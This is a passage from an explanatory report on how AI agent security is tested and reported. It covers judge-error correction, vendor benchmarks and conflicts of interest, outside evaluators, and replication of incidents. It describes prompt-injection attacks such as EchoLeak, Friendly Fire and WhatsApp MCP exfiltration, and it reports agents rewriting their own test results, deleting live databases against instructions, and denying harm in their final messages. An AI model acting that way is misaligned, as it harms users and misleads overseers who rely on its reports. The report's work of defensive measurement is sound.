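In this example, the calculation is (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which gives the original 5%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, with both error rates estimated from runs whose correct labels are known.

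The corrected figure depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Suppose the judge flagged five of 100 harmless runs. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is then about 2% to 11%. The corrected attack success rate is about 8% if the false-positive rate is 2%, but the formula gives a negative number if it is 11%, so the true rate could be zero. Although the tester has 2,000 runs, the small sample of 100 reviewed runs limits the precision of the corrected figure. A weak judge increases the uncertainty because the formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate. For GPT-4o-mini on the *INFUSE* sample, that difference is only about 0.5, which doubles any error in the numerator.

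Comparisons between products are even easier to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against correcting two models' rates with one shared set of error estimates. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against both agent A and agent B, and the judge catches 90% of those successes. A tends to quote hostile text when it warns the user, which the judge sometimes mistakes for a successful attack, so the false-positive rate is 5% for A and 2% for B. The judge then reports success rates of 9.25% for A and 6.4% for B. If the tester corrects both using A's error rates, the results are 5% for A and about 1.6% for B. The true rates are equal, but the correction widens the reported gap from 2.85 to about 3.4 percentage points, so the tester needs a separate reviewed sample for each agent.

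### When the agent can affect its own score

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop at Dagstuhl in Germany, covers tests in which the agent itself does security work, such as finding flaws in software. It lists three weaknesses of these benchmarks: agents can attack the benchmark, its tasks go out of date, and agents behave unpredictably while they run.

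Going out of date is mainly a fault in the tasks. An agent may score well on old flaws because it has seen the published fixes, even if the grader marks every answer correctly. The other two weaknesses can corrupt the scoring directly. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents inserted code through configuration files to rewrite their own test results. They also give a hypothetical example of an honest mistake, in which an agent writes a program to probe software for flaws, the agent's program crashes, and the agent reports the crash as a flaw in the software. The grader checks only that something crashed, so it gives the agent credit.

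State checks in prompt injection tests have the same weak point if they read files or logs that the agent can edit. An agent could erase the evidence of a successful attack while cleaning up after itself, without intending to deceive. Keeping the log outside the agent's reach prevents this. The paper recommends using canaries to catch agents that go looking for the answers. These are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look, and the score is void if one turns up in the agent's work. A canary wouldn't expose the mistaken crash, so the grader also has to repeat the crash on a clean copy of the software, without the agent's own program.

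## What is disclosed, and what the tester stands to gain

Most of the faults described so far can't be seen in the final percentage. A reader can catch them only if the tester publishes enough detail about the test, and a tester with something to sell may prefer to leave some of that detail out.

### The shortest useful disclosure

Readers need the nine facts below to interpret an attack success rate, and all nine would fit on a single page. The untraceable claim about 87% of downstream decisions came with none of them.

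| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The system and its version | Vendors update agents often, so an old figure may describe a product that no longer exists. |
| The harness and the agent's permissions | The same model may do no harm behind an approval step and a great deal without one. |
| The threat model | An attacker who can read the agent's reasoning has a large advantage over a stranger with an email account. |
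| The cases, and how the tester chose them | Attacks that the tester kept because they worked give a higher rate than a fair sample. |
| The number of attempts | An attack that works 4% of the time will more likely than not work at least once in 20 independent attempts. |
| The judge and the rule for success | On one benchmark, OpenAI's o1 started about five times as many attacks as it completed. |
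| The uncertainty | Forty cases run five times each usually carry less information than 200 different cases. |
| The funding | It shows which result the tester was hoping for, and so which mistakes the tester had least reason to look for. |
| The results left out | The published test may be the best of ten. |

Without these details, a buyer can easily compare two numbers that have little in common. VentureBeat describes two published figures for prompt injection. One is a score for robustness against known attacks on one part of the product. The other is an adaptive attacker's success rate per attempt across 129 browser environments. Google disclosed even less in its launch materials for Gemini 3, which described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number.

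A report that gives the number of attempts also needs to say whether an attempt is a single message or a conversation of several turns. Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models both ways in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network and security company Cisco. The models ranked differently under the two methods, so a buyer who saw a table based on only one could choose the wrong product.

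### Adversa's ranking of 100 agents

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) reported in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The figure comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (2026), in which Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov scored 100 agents for Adversa AI, which sells attack testing of AI systems.

The method Adversa AI describes bases its scores on public documents and does not involve sending any agent a hostile document. A chain of AI programs collects vendors' documentation, registers of known vulnerabilities and published research, then scores each agent on 21 factors. Other AI programs check the scores against the evidence, and people review whatever the programs flag and approve the final list.

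The 11% are the agents that Adversa calls "Fortified Leaders". They score at least 7 out of 15 for defences and at least 5 out of 10 for attack surface, meaning the number and severity of the ways an attacker could get in. Another 33% meet the same threshold for defences, but the headline counts them as failures because their attack surface is smaller.

Adversa's own summary made the mistake easy to make. A few lines from the 11%, Neelou and colleagues write that "One hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production". That claim is based on a different figure, the 98% of agents that, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, have the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world. Adversa counts every agent that has all three, however good its defences are, so nobody knows how many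 of the 98% would resist such an attack. Tech Times makes the error only in its headline, and the article explains the 11% correctly.

Both outlets call the ranking independent. It may well be independent of the vendors it ranks, but Adversa's business benefits when buyers worry about their agents. The project also uses the word in a special sense. Its leader, Neelou, told Help Net Security that "Independent verification means evidence from public sources". So the article's statement that 83% of claimed defences lack independent verification means that Adversa found no public evidence for them, not that anyone tested them and found that they failed.

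Adversa AI's ranking gives a closed-source agent at most 1 point out of 3 for a strong defence that outsiders can't verify. There are five kinds of defence, so an agent that keeps all of them secret can score at most 5 points, below the threshold of 7, even if it would stop every attack. Adversa does this deliberately to reward openness. That makes sense for a buyer's questionnaire, but it means the defence score partly measures documentation.

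Adversa publishes its weights, thresholds and formulas, which is more than most vendors do, and anyone can check how they behave. The main score combines attack surface (A), the damage a hijacked agent could do (B) and defences (D):

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

Adversa labels a score below 3 "Critical Risk" and one between 3 and 4 "High Risk". A modest agent with perfect defences (A = 2, B = 2, D = 15) scores 2.7, a critical risk. An agent with the largest possible attack surface, the greatest possible power to do damage and no defences scores 3.3, a better grade, so someone who reads only the label would choose the wrong agent. The score is meant to express how much capability a company can safely adopt, so agents that can't do much lose points by design.

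One of the ranking's main findings also results partly from how agents are scored. Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage. But Adversa calculates potential damage from abilities such as running code, changing files and reaching the network, and an agent has most of these abilities only through its tools.

The biggest gap in Adversa's disclosure is how much its scores vary. Adversa acknowledges that two raters may score the same agent differently and that its pipeline doesn't always reproduce its own scores exactly, but its description of the method gives no figure for either, so a reader can't tell whether an agent just below a threshold belongs there.

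### PromptArmor's FrontierBreach

*FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells assessments of the risks in other companies' AI products, does involve attacks. The benchmark takes tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of professional tasks, and adds attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers had found in the real world. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while an attacker tries to steal data or install ransomware.

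The leaderboard covers 22 models. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of runs against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and in 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor discloses the models, the source of the tasks, the effort setting (medium for every model) and a 95% interval for each rate.

The leaderboard doesn't give the number of test cases, but all 22 of its percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 210 (2.4% is five, and 91.4% is 192). The note "k=5" presumably means five runs per case, which would make 42 cases.

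If so, the intervals are probably too narrow. For a model with a 50% success rate, PromptArmor gives a margin of 7.1 percentage points, close to the 6.8 that 210 independent runs would give. But if the similarity between runs of the same case is 0.5, the 210 runs are equivalent to only 70 independent ones, by the earlier formula for effective sample size, and the margin grows to about 12 points.

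This matters most at the top of the table. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 is at 10.0%. The difference is five successes, which could all come from a single test case. PromptArmor also advertises FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. All five successful attacks on Gemini might come from one case too, which would make 2.4% a poor estimate of how often the model fails.

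PromptArmor presents high success rates as a strength of the benchmark because they show that its attacks still work on new models. They are a strength for someone looking for weaknesses, but a tester who wants high rates has a reason to keep the attacks that work and drop the others. The most useful number for interpreting this leaderboard would be how many attacks PromptArmor generated for each one it kept.

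Claude Opus 5 failed in 10.0% of runs in this test, but in none of the 720 attempts in the test of Auto Mode that Anthropic commissioned. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 33.3% of runs in this test and 5.8% of attempts in the commissioned test. The failure rates differ because the two tests used different attacks and harnesses. Each company published the kind of number that suits its business, but both tests ranked the two models in the same order, which is stronger evidence for that ranking than either test alone. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) says the usual problem with such scores is narrowness rather than dishonesty.

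### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection, and covers 78 models. Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks even though no attacker is involved, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

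Gray Swan's customers include the companies it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers private evaluations with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes with a new model. According to a press release carried by IT Business Net, *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), Gray Swan limits the conflict by paying for the public tests itself, keeping editorial control and publishing a policy on conflicts of interest. These safeguards are sensible, but Gray Swan could still lose a private contract by publishing a harsh score.

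NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and also makes its own models. Gray Swan's newest public attack competition shows no sign of favouritism, since NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. But that competition is separate from the benchmarks NVIDIA helped develop.

Gray Swan has a more direct interest in one of the results. On 2 December it added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is the name of its own line of hardened models. Gray Swan wrote and ran the test, and one of the entries carries its brand. That entry's score may be accurate, but it needs an outside check more than the others do.

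Such a check is difficult because Gray Swan keeps the test items private. It has a good reason to do so, since public items could end up in the training data of new models, which would then score well without being any safer. But outsiders then can't see whether a hostile text reached the agent or whether the scoring rule was sound, and Shaw's audit found both kinds of fault in another benchmark. Gray Swan could largely solve this problem by publishing items once it retires them, or by letting an outside reviewer inspect the current ones.

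Gray Swan's stated commitment to publish every result is valuable, but it covers only the tests Gray Swan runs, and the company doesn't run every test on every model. The chemical weapons safeguards benchmark covers 54 models, while the cheating benchmark covers 20. The tracker lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and nine for GPT-6.2 Sol, although both reports carry the same date. A result could be missing for many reasons, so an empty cell isn't evidence that a model passed.

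### Ten tests and one headline

A vendor can mislead readers with accurate numbers if it runs several tests and reports only the most striking one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this selective reporting weakens the evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain agent has a serious weakness. A security firm plans one test of it. If the weakness is real, the test will produce a headline with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the test will still produce one with probability 0.1, perhaps because the simulated inbox lacks a safeguard that the product has. The firm runs the test and gets its headline. The reader's belief should rise to:

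(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

Now suppose that the firm tried ten designs and published the best. If there is no real weakness, the chance that at least one design produces a headline anyway is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If there is one, a headline is almost certain. The reader's belief should then rise only to:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65) = 28%

The headline is the same in both cases, and the ten designs have taken away most of its value. Even a few extra designs make a difference:

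| Designs tried | Chance of a headline with no real weakness | Belief after the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 69% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 27% | 48% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | 22% |

The calculation assumes that all the designs have the same two probabilities, that they go wrong independently, that the firm publishes whenever it has a headline, and that the reader knows how many designs it tried. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. If all ten designs use the same faulty inbox, they tend to go wrong together. At the extreme, they provide only as much evidence as one test, which brings the belief back to 69%. On the other hand, a firm that adjusts each design after seeing the previous result could push the chance of a false headline above 65%.

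Publishing all ten results would solve the problem. On the same assumptions, six headlines out of ten would raise the reader's belief to 95%, while five would leave it at 20%. One extra headline would matter less in practice because real tests overlap, but a reader who knows the full count can at least tell a consistent result from a lucky one.

Companies that sell agents can do the reverse and publish only tests that find nothing. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious weakness, a single planned test that finds nothing should lower that estimate to about 3%. If the company ran ten tests and published one that found nothing, the estimate should fall only to 14%.

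Selective publication matters much less for a demonstration on a live product, because one success is enough to show that the attack is possible. The failed attempts matter only if the vendor also claims that the attack usually works, or that the product is less secure than a competing one.

### What sponsorship does in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how a sponsor's interest affects published results. A Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), draws on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sources of funding. Studies with industry funding reported favourable results for effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 40 in 100 of the other studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 51 in 100 of the industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded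 studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For side effects, the interval was too wide to show a difference.

The industry-funded studies didn't look worse on the usual checks of study quality, and they did slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers inferred a bias that the standard checks don't detect. A sponsor can run a study well and still favour its own treatment by comparing it with a weak one, or by not publishing studies with unfavourable results.

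Both of these have close equivalents in agent security. A vendor can test its agent against old attacks, or compare its defence with a badly configured rival. It is reasonable to expect a bias in the same direction, but the 1.27 can't be used to estimate its size. That figure describes how many studies favour a product, so nobody can use it to adjust a vendor's 30% success rate. The studies it compares also differed in other ways, and part of the gap may exist because companies pay to test products that already look promising.

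The effect could well be stronger in agent tests. Regulators read drug trials closely, and researchers have to register most trials before they start, which makes failures harder to hide. Agent tests have no such system. They are also cheap enough that a vendor could afford to try a hundred designs and publish one. Wang and Mannby ran more than 58,000 trials for about $1,100.

Unlike in medicine, the direction of the bias depends on what the vendor sells. If a seller of agents and a seller of defences publish similar failure rates for the same product, their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two sellers of defences, because their interests are opposed.

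### Letting outsiders in

A developer that can't publish everything can let outsiders examine the evidence and report on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded this kind of access in late 2026.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from the nonprofit METR access like that of its own employees. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to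 publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay can be harmless, such as one that gives engineers time to fix a flaw, but a report that appears after customers have chosen a product is of little use to them.

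An earlier investigation at OpenAI is an example of such terms. In August 2026 METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the range of dates the investigators could examine, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

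The first set of records wasn't complete enough. METR said so in an early version of the report, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a more comprehensive set. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but an outside investigator depends heavily on the company's cooperation. If OpenAI had refused, METR could only have published its complaint.

METR also found an easy way to make redactions less damaging. The report states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers can't see the missing material, but they know whether the investigators thought it mattered. METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the full version and judged the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

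*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what this kind of access can reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate by Anthropic's own estimate but gave readers the wrong impression. Only someone with the private version could have noticed this, and the public still had to take METR's word for the underlying figures.

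None of these arrangements covers Adversa, PromptArmor or the many smaller companies that sell defences. A more practical remedy for them, already used in medicine, is to publish a dated list of planned tests before running them and then report the result of each. A vendor could still run trial versions in private and register only the promising ones, so registration would reduce selective publication without ending it. But it would cost almost nothing and would let readers see how many planned tests a headline result came from.

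## Reproducing demonstrations, tests and incidents

Even a complete disclosure only describes how a tester got a result. To check the result, someone else has to try to reproduce it. There are three ways to do this, and they support different claims.

| Check | What the checker does | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the tester's own code and attacks again | The failure is possible, and the test rate is right for that version and that test |
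| Independent rebuild | Writes a new test from the published description | The test rate doesn't depend on one tester's code, and a comparison holds if both tests rank the systems in the same order |
| Reconstruction of an incident | Turns the report of a real failure into an experiment, with and without the supposed cause | The failure is possible, and the supposed cause can produce it |

None of these checks can measure how often a failure happens in real use, because whoever runs the check decides how often the agent is exposed to the danger.

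A rerun also repeats the original tester's mistakes. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the harness left out 39 of the 43 attacks without warning, and anyone rerunning the code would have left them out too. Somebody writing a new harness would probably have noticed the omission. But if a rebuild gives a different result, that alone doesn't show which version is wrong.

### Confirming a demonstration

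One success is enough for a demonstration, but readers still need a reason to believe that it happened.

The most direct way to confirm a demonstration is to publish the attack so that others can try it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) did this for an agent that could read and send WhatsApp messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In one experiment, the user had also installed a tool that the attacker controlled, and the agent sent the user's chat history to the attacker. In another, the attacker only had to send the user a message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts.

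Invariant Labs printed the text of both attacks and disclosed that the first text failed in the second experiment until the researchers adapted it. The post doesn't give the number of attempts or name the model, so readers can't work out a success rate from it. The post also advertises the company's security platform, but that matters little because others can test the claim themselves.

Outsiders can't rerun some demonstrations, and for those the best confirmation available is an acknowledgement from the product's maker. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send private information to an attacker. The attack, EchoLeak, is known as "zero-click" because the user didn't have to open the email. However, the user did have to ask Copilot about a topic the email mentioned, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’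 AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers.

Microsoft also gave the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. This is strong evidence that the flaw was real, since Microsoft could inspect the system and had nothing to gain from admitting a flaw that didn't exist. The record, published by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the flaw was. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the basis that an attacker couldn't alter data or reach beyond the vulnerable component. Neither score measures how often anyone used the attack. The record lists no exploitation, and Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) also reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before it became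 public.

Makers acknowledge flaws in different ways. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Anthropic released patches and assigned a CVE number after demonstrations at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Google rated its flaw 10, the maximum severity, and changed which material its coding agent trusts when it runs unattended. A missing CVE number isn't evidence against a demonstration, because some attacks fall outside the makers' disclosure policies.

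The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that sells no defences, published the Friendly Fire attack in July 2026. In its *Exploit Brief*, a user asks a coding agent to check an open-source library for security problems, and files that an attacker has added to the library lead the agent to run the attacker's program on the user's computer. The researchers developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on two newer Claude models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer Claude models detected that something about the program didn't fit but ran it anyway.

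The public code replaces the malicious program with a harmless one. Anyone can check whether an agent runs it, but an agent has less reason to refuse a harmless program. The AI Now Institute offers the original program to AI labs and researchers on request. The institute reports that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no count of successes or failures.

A publisher with no product to sell can still have a position to defend. The AI Now Institute concludes that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and that developers can't fix the weakness in the model itself. One attack on four models can't establish either conclusion. The Hacker News (2026) reports two limits: the attack needed an optional mode in which the agent approves most of its own commands, and nobody had reported its use by real attackers. (The first limit soon mattered less, because Auto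 Mode, Anthropic's version of that mode, became the default for most subscribers in August.)

### SquareX and Perplexity

Sometimes a maker denies a claim and changes the product anyway. In November 2025 the browser security company SquareX reported that Comet, Perplexity's browser, had a hidden interface that let its built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes a demonstration in which a malicious extension posing as one of Comet's own used the interface to run ransomware. The same page advertises SquareX's security product.

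Perplexity called SquareX's demonstration "fake security research". According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, Perplexity said the scenario was contrived because someone would have to trick a user into loading malware by hand or tamper with the extension from inside Perplexity. It also said that Comet asks users for consent before running local commands. SquareX replied that the demonstration was meant to show what the interface allowed, that other methods of attack would need less help from the user, and that its researchers never saw a request for permission.

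The companies disagree even about the bug report. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity says it received a link to a document it couldn't open, asked for access and got no reply.

SquareX published its findings on 19 November. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports SquareX's claim that Perplexity then disabled the interface without announcing it. Perplexity acknowledged taking measures out of caution. SquareX said three external researchers had replicated the attack, but TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* doesn't name them.

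The evidence supports a narrow version of SquareX's claim. Perplexity accepts that Comet could run local commands but disputes that an attacker could realistically get into a position to use this. A security architect at Menlo Security, another security company, also thought the attack had to clear "a significant bar", according to Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*. The change to Comet doesn't settle whether the attack was realistic, because a cautious company might remove the feature either way.

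Whether Comet asked for permission is a simple factual question that a rerun could have answered, but SquareX's demonstration stopped working after the update. Nor was there an earlier outside test to consult, since the AI Agent Index found no third-party testing of Comet. (Trail of Bits published its audit in 2026.)

### Rebuilding an incident with a control

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the database behind a customer's live site, despite instructions to change nothing. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. That is plausible, but the agent might have caused the damage even if the two had used separate databases.

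Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested explanations like this one. For each incident, their system, ROGUE-AI, builds an offline copy of the agent's surroundings with the supposed cause in place, and a matched control that lacks only that cause. In the Replit case, a user asks the agent to repair a search function. If the agent runs the project's tests to check its repair, the tests wipe 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The researchers then calculate:

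effect of the cause = harm rate with the cause − harm rate in the control

Five current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs, and the records survived in all 15 control runs. That is good evidence that the shared database was dangerous, but the rate varied widely between models. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, never wiped the records in 60 further runs.

AI agents did most of the work of finding and rebuilding incidents. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, according to a news headline, an AI agent had wiped a completed series of a Swedish TV programme, but the broadcaster concluded that people had made the mistake.

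The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an agent's own action caused the harm. Their definition of "incident" is broader than most and includes demonstrations on real products and failures in vendors' tests. They sorted the 199 into 38 classes by setting and cause, then chose the best-documented cases from each class and some others. This produced 108 replications of 96 incidents.

Each replication had to pass several checks. A script that acted recklessly had to cause the harm when the supposed cause was present, but never in the control. The builder couldn't add pressure or hints that weren't in the original report, and a model from another company reviewed the build. A program judged the harm from the final state of files, accounts and messages, because agents often misreport what they have done. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of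 136 harmful runs.

### How many incidents reproduced

Each of the five models ran every condition three times. Depending on the model, they caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the supposed cause and in at most 1% of control runs. Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. That figure uses the most generous of several possible standards, which can be worked out from their results:

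| Standard | Replications that meet it, out of 108 |
|---|---|
| The five current models caused significantly more harm than in the control | 32 (30%) |
| A current model caused harm at least once | 57 (53%) |
| Any model did, including older and weaker ones | 80 (74%) |
| Any model did, including after changes to the replication | 96 (89%) |

In later changes, the researchers could only give the agent more turns, remove something that the report didn't mention or restore a detail that it did, and they made the same change to the control. Some failures recurred only with older models. A $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, for instance, happened again only with Llama 3.1 8B, so it is better described as a mistake that current models no longer make.

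Published attacks were the hardest to reproduce. Twelve replications of prompt injections against real products caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs with the current models. ROGUE-AI never reproduced EchoLeak, even though Microsoft had confirmed it. In four other cases, the attack sent stolen data out through images that the real product loaded automatically in the agent's reply, but the replication at first lacked this feature. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a demonstration, especially one that the product's maker has confirmed.

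### Which supposed causes held up

The ranges below run from the least to the most affected of the five models.

| Supposed cause | Replications | Harm rate with the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered tool | 13 | 49–73% |
| No limit or approval for a high-impact action | 19 | 29–44% |
| Agent went beyond its task | 9 | 21–45% |
| Wrong target, such as the wrong database | 10 | 17–21% |
| Agent ignored an explicit rule | 8 | 0–30% |
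| Planted instructions, as in prompt injection | 43 | 0–28% |
| False statements by the agent | 4 | 0–20% |
| Botched recovery from an error | 2 | 0–17% |
| Persuasion in conversation | 2 | 0% |

Harm occurred in at most 3% of control runs, except in the persuasion tests, where one model caused harm in 11% of control runs and in none of the runs with persuasion. Two replications are too few to rule out an effect of persuasion, but they provide no evidence for one.

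Malicious tools have the highest rates partly because some of them do harm as soon as an agent uses them, whatever the purpose. In two replications, a malicious mail server copied every message to an outsider, so any email sent through it counted as harm.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injections for all five models. Such replications match most of the real-world harm in their collection. But the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were effectively the same, at 29% without an attacker and 28% with prompt injections. The injections were also static, so a determined attacker could do better.

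To learn why agents took the harmful step, the researchers changed one thing at a time in the 7 to 11 replications where each model had caused harm most often. When a note after each tool result named the danger and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. Harm rates for the other four models also fell, though the highest was still 62%. Rates stayed between 83% and 98% with a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, and between 67% and 80% when the user's rule was repeated. This suggests that the agents often failed to connect an ordinary step with its consequence, and that repeating the rule did little to help.

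The researchers also rebuilt the start of the Hugging Face incident that METR investigated. They ran 70 agents, 35 of which couldn't finish their task because they lacked a key. The agents' configuration listed a shared message board that nobody had told them to use, and 11 of the 35 posted requests for the key there. When the configuration listed a read-only board instead, no agent posted. The significance test for this result treats the agents as independent, but all 35 had read other agents' posts, so they are closer to a single run. The later break-in relied on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline copy couldn't include.

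### What a reconstruction leaves open

A successful replication shows that the supposed cause can produce the harm in the tested models. It doesn't prove what happened in the original incident, because the researchers had no access to the companies' logs and rarely knew which model was involved.

The result can also depend on who builds the replication. As a check, another AI agent rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. One model caused harm at similar rates on both sets, in 11 of 30 runs on the new versions and 11 of 33 on the old ones. But the old and new versions matched in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. Chance explains some of the disagreement, since each version had only about three runs. Even so, the average over many replications is more trustworthy than the result of any single one.

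Some controls were also faulty. Of the 32 replications with a significant effect, five had no control that changed only the supposed cause of the incident. Including the two that counted any email as harm, up to seven of the 32 results are in doubt.

ROGUE-AI ran ten replications of destructive actions on two real products, Claude Code and Codex. Each product caused harm in only one of the ten, the same one for both. The same models behaved similarly in ROGUE-AI's own harness, which suggests that the harness didn't distort those ten cases. There is no such check for browsers, email assistants or payments.

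### Why an honest rerun can fail

Security failures are difficult to reproduce even in ordinary software. CVE-Genie, an automated system that Wang and colleagues compare with their own, reproduced 428 of 841 known vulnerabilities. Agents add another difficulty because the outcome depends on the model's actions, which may differ between runs.

In one ROGUE-AI replication, an agent edited a wiki without approval in 12 of 30 repeated runs. If the true rate is 40%, someone who ran the test three times would have a 22% chance (0.6³) of seeing no failure, and might wrongly report that the finding couldn't be reproduced. Testers can't just turn this variation off. The AI Now Institute notes that Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical outputs even with the randomness setting at zero, and that OpenAI no longer offers the setting for GPT-5.

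The product may also have changed. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so nobody outside the company can go back to the version that was vulnerable to EchoLeak. A developer can withdraw a model, change the software around it or add a filter. When Wang and colleagues tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 replications, and a set-up error removed another 15. In the remaining 63 replications, the model caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. If the researchers had counted the empty replies as safe runs, Sonnet 5.5's harm rate would have been even lower.

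Finally, the checker may not have the harness or the test cases, as with Gray Swan's private test items.

### Public code and reproducible results

Publishing code removes only some of these obstacles. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (September 2026) and looked closely at 22 that had attacked agents and released at least some material, such as code, attack texts or data. They warn that public material lets others inspect a study but doesn't establish that its results are reproducible. The material may be incomplete or no longer run, or it may depend on a closed model or an outside service that has since changed.

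The review's table lists only eight of the 22 studies as releasing evaluation scripts or configurations, though others may include these in their code. Baek and colleagues selected studies that had released something, so their review can't show how common such releases are in the field.

They also found that the evidence was narrow. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents, and seven tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they examined covered only single agents, but ten of the 11 also came from the 22 studies, so the two sets of evidence overlap. Few studies tested whether an attack persists from one session to the next, which can't be inferred from its immediate success.

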